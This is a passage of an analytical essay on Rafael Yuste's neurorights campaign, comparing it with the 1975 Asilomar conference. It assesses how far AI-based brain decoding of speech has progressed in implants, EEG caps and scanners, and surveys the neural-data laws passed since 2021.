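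Defenders of the conference reply that it earned public trust because the people with most to gain from the research warned of its risks. They point out that reporters attended, that NIH later added non-scientists to its advisory committee, and that nobody is known to have fallen ill from an escaped recombinant organism. The health record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the danger may have been small from the start. The pause itself is stronger evidence, because competitive scientists gave up experiments they badly wanted to do, and a law could hardly have stopped them so quickly.

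In the early twentieth century, prominent geneticists promoted eugenics, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that it inspired. The experts were a source of the danger in that case, which counts against Yuste's claim, made to both the senators and Colado, that science has an impeccable record of service to humanity.

Yuste suggested to the senators that anyone about to lead a country might first have a brain scan, and might not pass if the amygdala, a region involved in aggression, was too active. He also asked why doctors should not repair the brains of people who kill. He stressed that he was naive about politics and that the decisions belonged to the senators. Still, requiring a brain scan for office fits poorly with a right to mental privacy.

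### How well the model fits neurotechnology

The biologists of 1975 feared that bacteria would escape by accident, so on that point their interests matched the public's. A company that sells a headset, however, may want neural data to leave the device because it can use or sell the data. Rules therefore need much stronger enforcement in a business than in a laboratory, where people will follow them to protect themselves.

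The idea of containment carries over better than this suggests. Yuste and Goering recommend federated learning, in which an algorithm trains on each user's own device and sends back only what it has learned, while the raw data stay there. Goering and colleagues add that companies should encrypt brain data from the recording site onwards, process them as close to that site as possible and transmit only the minimum. These measures are barriers against escape, like a sealed cabinet. A regulator could even grade these barriers as NIH did, with light rules for a signal that moves a cursor and strict ones for a recording that might reveal speech, but someone would have to make companies adopt them.

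Berg doubted that his model would work once industry took over. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public as early as possible, and warned that it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. In 1975, nearly all the work on recombinant DNA was publicly funded, and Genentech, the first company built on it, did not yet exist.

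In 2017 Yuste and Goering put industry spending on neurotechnology at $100 million a year. The US BRAIN Initiative had by then spent more than $500 million in about four years, so public and private spending were already roughly equal. By 2021 Goering and colleagues, including Yuste, thought companies were probably spending more than public funders. If Berg was right, time was running out for a neurotechnology conference like Asilomar when the Morningside Group met, and it is probably now too late for one.

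Yuste does not ask for a pause either. Biologists lost some months of work to the 1974 pause, but no patient was waiting for a treatment made with recombinant DNA. Many patients now depend on brain implants or hope for better ones. University laboratories could stop on their own, but companies would carry on without them. These are good reasons not to ask for a pause, but by pausing, the biologists proved that they meant what they said, and Yuste's campaign requires no similar sacrifice from his own laboratory.

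Yuste also takes nearly the opposite approach to regulation from the Asilomar biologists, who regulated particular experiments and did not address citizens' rights. In the Madrid debate he told a story about a Buddhist queen who saw her subjects hurting their feet and ordered her vizier to carpet the roads. The vizier covered their feet instead, and so invented shoes. Yuste meant that human rights protect each person however technology develops, and that once those rights are in place, companies "can develop what they want".

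Despite large gaps, such as life insurance, the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is a better precedent for what Yuste wants than either Asilomar or Vienna. It bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Congress took 13 years to pass it, but did so before most Americans had taken a genetic test, and with only one vote against in the two chambers. The Act deals with companies, personal data and inferences about individuals, and it did not require any laboratory to stop work.

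### Was the Columbia meeting another Asilomar?

Like the 1975 conference, the Morningside Group's meeting in May 2017 lasted three days and followed a preparatory meeting. Batir, Yuste and colleagues (2016) describe the preparatory meeting, a symposium that Yuste and Goering held at Columbia the year before to get neuroscientists, engineers and bioethicists talking across the divide between the sciences and the humanities. The organisers chose the subjects in both cases. According to Goering and colleagues, the 2017 organisers identified the four areas of concern in advance, and the participants then refined and endorsed them. Yuste told the senators "nos encerramos tres días" ("we shut ourselves away for three days"). Kennedy had disliked roughly this kind of seclusion at the 1975 conference.

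Yuste's group was more varied than the one at Asilomar, though. Columbia Magazine lists lawyers as well as ethicists among its experts, whereas the only lawyers at Asilomar were a handful of guests. The group also seems to have understood the objection about public involvement. It did not involve the public in its own work, but in the *Nature* paper it asked governments to set up their own deliberative bodies with members from all parts of society, and in 2021 it called for "democratic and inclusive summits" to write global guidelines.

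The two meetings differ most in how their conclusions would be put into practice. The biologists at Asilomar set conditions for their own experiments, which NIH was ready to enforce, while the Columbia group produced recommendations, most of which other people would have to carry out.

### Recent meetings on the brain

Brain scientists met at Asilomar from 10 to 12 November 2025 to consider neural organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and assembloids, which combine several organoids. The conference's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), includes a section on the 1975 precedent and the lessons of genome editing.

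In the executive summary of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, the organisers argue that current oversight is inadequate because university review boards look at one protocol at a time, professional societies update their guidelines too slowly, and no international body watches the whole field. The organisers also ask how to stop clinics from selling unproven organoid therapies to desperate patients, and whether someone could use organoids to test biological weapons, a subject that was not on the 1975 agenda. The comparison with 1975 fits organoids better than headsets, since organoids are still mainly used in laboratories, but the clinics would be a commercial problem that containment rules do not cover.

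BrainMind planned its own meeting, Asilomar for the Brain and Mind, for 2026. To justify it, BrainMind cites the "pacing problem", meaning that regulation cannot keep up with innovation, and notes that much neurotechnology work is privately funded and has no public oversight. It also says the 1975 principles influenced how science was funded.

That last point may explain its approach of working through investors. An earlier gathering of investors set up two working groups, one to draft an agreement between investors and company founders and the other to draft a matrix for rating ethical and reputational risks. BrainMind expected both groups to present their work at the 2026 meeting. Yuste helped lead a session on the first brain data law at the network's 2024 forum.

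An investors' agreement is a sensible way to adapt the 1975 model to an industry, because NIH's power over biologists also came from funding. But NIH funded most of the field, while a founder who dislikes one investor's conditions can look for another investor.

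## Whether AI brain decoding is still at an early stage

Yuste's argument depends on neurotechnology being at an early stage. He told the Spanish Senate in December 2024 that it was too late to start again with the internet, but that neurotechnology was only beginning and had not yet affected anyone in the room. He said that within five or ten years people would wear a device on their heads as they now carry a phone. He is too late by his own standard if ordinary headsets can already turn thoughts into words, but if that is still decades away, legislators are writing rules for machines that nobody can yet describe.

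Yuste thinks AI has shortened the time available, and told Colado that it already helps decipher brain activity, including words, images and emotions. His colleague Jared Genser adds that companies are storing recordings that better algorithms could decode later. Yuste also cites AI as an example of delay, telling Columbia University that people developed it before they had guidelines for using it ethically.

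He also told the senators that engineers copied deep neural networks from the visual circuits that his doctoral supervisor, Torsten Wiesel, studied in cats. This is roughly true of networks that recognise images, but the language models in many brain decoders have a quite different design.

Yuste expects devices that decode brain activity to arrive well before devices that influence it. In an undated interview on Beppe Grillo's blog, *Il futuro della neurotecnologia*, he said headbands that decipher mental activity were about ten years away and devices that feed information into the brain would follow about ten years later. In WIRED's *Big Tech Wants to Harvest Your Thoughts* (2026), he said scientists had just built a machine that decodes language and would have one that interferes with thought in another ten years.

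The order is probably right. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) reports that people whose brains are stimulated through implanted electrodes feel buzzing, tapping or cooling when the current goes to the area for touch, and see spots of light that do not form a picture when it goes to the area for sight. Yuste's example of writing to the brain without surgery is a Boston University study that, he says, used magnetic stimulation to improve older people's memory by 30%. He seems to mean a 2022 trial by Grover and colleagues, which used a weak alternating current instead of magnets.

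### How a speech decoder works

Most speech decoders read the part of the brain that controls the mouth. When a paralysed person tries to speak, neurons in the motor cortex still send commands to the lips, tongue and larynx, but the commands don't reach the muscles. A typical system turns these commands into text in four steps.

1. The person tries to say sentences that appear on a screen while electrodes record the activity.
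2. A computer cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how active the neurons near each electrode are.
3. A neural network, which has learned from thousands of these sentences, estimates which speech sound the person was attempting in each slice. English has about 40.
4. A language model, which has learned which words tend to follow which, picks the likeliest sentence.

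Researchers usually score the result by word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I count the words that the decoder substituted, dropped or inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct sentence. At 25%, roughly one word in four is wrong. The language model can compensate for an unclear recording, but it can also produce a fluent sentence from no signal, so a fair test must include running the decoder on noise.

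### What implants can do

Implanted decoders have improved quickly. In August 2023 Edward Chang's team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on Ann Johnson, who had lost her speech to a stroke 18 years earlier. With 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain, she produced 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. A Stanford team published a similar result the same day, using tiny electrodes that penetrate the cortex. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, got the error rate below 3% for a man with motor neurone disease, who used the system at home for months.

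Yuste exaggerates the San Francisco result. He told EFF, an American digital-rights group, in a 2025 podcast that Chang had decoded the patient's "inner speech" and her emotions. She was silently trying to speak, and the system recognised the facial expressions she was trying to make, not what she felt. On the same podcast Genser gave the accuracy as 95%, but about a quarter of the words were wrong. Yuste also said that Chang rang him in the middle of the night, alarmed that "we just cloned her". The call supports Yuste better than his summary of the science does, because it shows a second builder worrying about his own machine.

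The study that does concern inner speech appeared in *Cell* in August 2025. Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford asked four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex to imagine saying sentences without trying to move. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* (Yuste, 2025), a column for Columbia, Yuste writes that the researchers could detect 125,000 imagined words with 74% precision. The 125,000 is the size of the vocabulary the decoder could choose from, and 74% was the best result, since error rates with that vocabulary ranged from 26% to 54%.

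Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up words that participants had not been asked to say. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder detected some of the numbers. When they responded to open-ended prompts, such as recalling a favourite line from a film, it produced mostly gibberish. The team then built two safeguards. One trained the decoder to ignore inner speech, and the other kept it off until the user imagined an unusual password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The study is the best evidence for Yuste's fear of mind-reading, and it also shows that engineers can address the risk when they design a decoder.

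### What works without surgery

Yuste's claims about wearable devices are much weaker. His column says that several studies, including one by Meta, have shown "effective language decoding with EEG caps". EEG (electroencephalography) measures faint electrical signals through the scalp. Meta's own figures hardly support him. In a study from February 2025, Jarod Lévy and colleagues had 35 volunteers memorise short sentences and type them. Their decoder got 67% of the characters wrong with EEG and 32% wrong with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields but requires a shielded room and a scanner weighing about half a tonne. Because the volunteers were typing, the decoder could also use the brain's commands to the hands. An earlier Meta study from 2023 used recordings of people listening to speech.

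Yuste's favourite example is an Australian study. He told the senators that a Sydney team had deciphered 40 to 50% of the words that 19 volunteers were thinking, and described a video of a young man mentally ordering coffee. According to Fundación para el Periodismo's *Rafael Yuste advierte sobre la manipulación cerebral*, he said on another occasion that the device decoded words the volunteer wanted to write on a computer. The study, which Yiqun Duan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney presented in December 2023, used recordings of people silently reading text. The university said there were 29 participants. The 40% score measured the share of the decoder's words that also appeared in the correct text.

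Even that score overstates what the cap contributed. In tests of such systems, the software usually gave the model the correct earlier words as it guessed the next one. In 2024 Hyejeong Jo and colleagues, including Duan, found that models of this type did about as well on random noise as on brain recordings, so their scores came mostly from the language model. The cap study is therefore poor evidence that a cap can read thoughts, and Yuste should stop relying on it.

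He also cites a more accurate study from Japan without naming it. He may mean a 2024 study by the Tokyo company Araya, which recorded one person speaking aloud for 175 hours. Its model chose the right phrase from a list of candidates 48% of the time.

The best-known scanner study comes from the University of Texas at Austin. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues had three volunteers listen to 16 hours of podcasts in an fMRI machine, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Their decoder then produced rough paraphrases of new stories, often capturing the gist but getting most of the exact words wrong. The decoder also worked, though less well, when the volunteers imagined telling a story or watched silent films.

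| Study | People | Recorder | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 1 | Electrodes in the cortex | Tried to speak | 62 words a minute, 24% of words wrong |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1 | Electrodes on the brain's surface | Silently tried to speak | 78 words a minute, 25% of words wrong |
| Davis, 2024 | 1 | Electrodes in the cortex | Tried to speak | About 32 words a minute, under 3% of words wrong |
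| Stanford, 2025 | 4 | Electrodes in the cortex | Imagined speaking | 26–54% of words wrong |
| Texas, 2023 | 3 | fMRI scanner | Mostly listened | Gist of the story, over 90% of words wrong |
| Meta, 2025 | 35 | MEG scanner or EEG cap | Typed | 32% (MEG) or 67% (EEG) of characters wrong |

The Texas team also tested whether the decoder needed a person's cooperation. A model trained on other people's brain activity did barely better than chance, and volunteers could disrupt decoding by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training for a new person to about an hour of silent films, so decoding now takes less cooperation, although the person still has to lie in the scanner. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* reports that one of the decoder's makers later wondered whether people would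 think the team was "creating something terrible".

Genser told Coda Story that wearable devices would decode 75 to 80 words a minute with 90% accuracy within a few years. That would be roughly as fast as Chang's implant and more accurate, and nothing in the EEG results suggests that such a device is close. The skull blurs together the signals of millions of neurons, so a cap will not automatically match an implant's performance. Larger datasets and better models will help, but nobody knows how much. WIRED judged in its 2026 article that wearable EEG could not yet decode thoughts as the California and Texas teams had.

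Amazon CTO Werner Vogels expects non-invasive brain interfaces to become part of daily life by the end of the decade, according to Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026). He expects the first devices to turn deliberate intentions into actions. He cites Meta's typing decoder as evidence and argues that few healthy people would accept brain surgery just to use a computer faster.

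### Could companies decode old recordings later?

On the EFF podcast, Genser said that the maker of Muse, a meditation headband, holds a hundred million hours of customers' recordings. He suggested that in three or four years the company could use them to work out in words what people had been thinking while they meditated.

Future algorithms are unlikely to decode customers' thoughts from recordings made with Muse headbands. The headbands have only a few electrodes, on the forehead and behind the ears, and no algorithm can recover detail that they never picked up. Researchers also train decoders on examples in which they know what the person was saying, hearing or typing, and nobody knows what a customer was thinking during a given minute of meditation.

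A more modest worry is more convincing, which is that better algorithms may well extract more information about brain diseases and mental states from old headset data. Genser also said that analysts can already find signs of some brain diseases in such data and recognise about a dozen mental states. An insurer could be interested in this information even if it didn't reveal someone's thoughts.

### What companies already do

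The NeuroRights Foundation published its review of 30 consumer companies' user agreements in April 2024. Its leaders describe the findings inconsistently. Yuste told the senators that all 30 companies took ownership of the data, but Genser told EFF that one of them, Unicorn, left the data on the user's device and never received it. WIRED summarises the review more cautiously, saying that all but one company had unrestricted access to users' brain data and two-thirds could share it with third parties. WIRED's Chinese edition on Huxiu adds that two companies had sold such data, whereas Yuste told Colado that most of them do.

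Even if few companies sell the data today, terms like these give customers little protection if a company changes its plans.

Some kinds of brain monitoring need no speech decoding and are already past the early stage that Yuste describes. WIRED describes Emotiv headsets that track office workers' attention, and BrainCo headbands that monitored Chinese schoolchildren until a press report led to the project's end. Police in Dubai have shown suspects pictures of objects while using an EEG device to check for the brief signal that accompanies recognition. One murder suspect reportedly confessed after seeing the weapon.

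### The laws so far

Legislators have moved faster since 2021 than his comparison with the bomb would suggest.

- **October 2021:** Chile amended its constitution through Law 21.383. *Neuroderechos en Chile, entendido como el derecho a seguir siendo humanos* (2023) treats it as the first constitutional protection of neurorights in the world.
- **December 2023:** The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul passed a similar amendment, which also requires companies to be transparent.
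- **April and September 2024:** Colorado and then California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws.
- **May and June 2025:** Montana extended its genetic privacy law to neural data, and Connecticut added such data to its general privacy law, with effect from July 2026.
- **November 2025:** UNESCO's member states adopted their non-binding recommendation.
- **June 2026:** Data protection authorities from Spain, Portugal and Latin America agreed on a document calling for limits on neurotechnology, as ElHuffPost's *Los expertos en privacidad coinciden* (2026) reports. It is not law either.

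Emotiv began selling headsets in 2009 and Muse in 2014, so all of these measures came after the products, though before any wearable that can decode ordinary sentences. Yuste is therefore late in addressing the collection of neural data but early in addressing the decoding of speech. A law that restricts collection now could still limit the data available to later decoders.

Europe has been slower. Yuste told the senators that when he asked the Spanish data protection agency about adding brain data to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, he learned that an amendment might take another 15 years. By the time Colado interviewed him a year later, the Spanish region of Cantabria had drafted a digital health bill that would protect such data.

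### The cost of early rules

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Yuste's examples of social media and the bomb only illustrate the danger of waiting. But legislators who act early must guess which harms will matter. The data protection authorities, for instance, propose banning "digital twins" of dead people, which may or may not become a serious problem.

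A wrong guess about whether AI brain decoding is still at an early stage could harm patients. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay from MIT, argues that withholding AI-enabled implants from people who cannot speak or move is "not ethically neutral" when the devices could plausibly restore communication. Yuste would agree, and the laws he has helped to pass mostly govern consumer data and leave medical implants to health regulators.

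Yuste has a good answer to the dilemma on privacy. In his Columbia column he praises the American approach of defining neural data and applying existing rules on sensitive information, because it needs no "extensive discussion of future scenarios". The dilemma is harder to resolve for free will and personal identity. Nobody yet sells a device that takes over a customer's decisions, so legislators who want to protect free will from neurotechnology have little evidence to use beyond experiments on mice.

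### Whether existing rights are enough

In *Novel Neurorights* (2022), Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, argues that campaigners should stop lobbying for neurorights. He points out that drafters make human rights abstract to cover unforeseen cases, and that courts and treaty bodies keep reinterpreting them. In his view, adding five more could devalue the rest. He also complains that Yuste's group had not examined existing law before declaring it inadequate, and says that expertise in neuroscience is not expertise in regulation.

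The treaty study that Yuste mentioned to Colado answers the complaint about missing homework, since it appeared a few months after Bublitz's paper. But Yuste went on to say that it was risky, "even unprofessional", to claim that the laws are perfect and need never change. That criticism doesn't apply to Bublitz, who expects new technology to require changes in the law and wants lawyers to develop existing rights to meet it.

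The two sides are closer than they sound. Genser told EFF that treaties already protect some of these interests and that others may need further interpretation. Rollnert-Liern (2026) offers such an interpretation, reading the existing freedom of thought as a near-absolute barrier against exposing or altering what people think. A new right would still have the practical advantage that someone with a complaint about a headset could cite it in court, as the Chilean customer did.

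Yuste's claim that companies selling headsets are "not regulated at all" is wrong. Telos' *Neurotecnologia neuroetica y neuroderecho* (2025) says that few laws deal specifically with wellness devices, but that general rules on advertising, consumer protection, personal data and liability apply to them.

### Whether neural data are special

In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (November 2026), the Spanish legal philosopher Pablo de Lora asked why neural data should worry anyone, and whether others can trace them to an individual as they can DNA. Researchers have matched people to their EEG recordings, though less reliably than with DNA. But a headset company usually has the customer's name already, and what it doesn't know is the customer's mood, health or attention. Colorado's legislators missed this, because their law covers neural data only when a company uses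 or intends to use them to identify someone.

Bublitz objects more broadly to the "neuro" in neurorights, since most threats to privacy and identity do not come from neurotechnology. Yuste usually answers that the brain differs from other organs because it generates the mind. In an August 2026 interview with the Buenos Aires newspaper La Prensa, *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, he repeated his fear that someone could turn people into puppets. That fear is a reason to regulate technology that alters brain activity, but it does not explain why a brain recording from a headband deserves more protection than a search history.

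In 2024, the Basque senator Mario Zubiaga told Yuste that Instagram already knows what its users want before they do, and asked why anyone would need to enter the brain. Yuste agreed that Instagram and Facebook know a great deal, but replied that a company with access to the brain would know more about people than they know about themselves, including what is unconscious. He may be right about future devices, but a company would probably learn more from a customer's phone than from the headsets on sale today.
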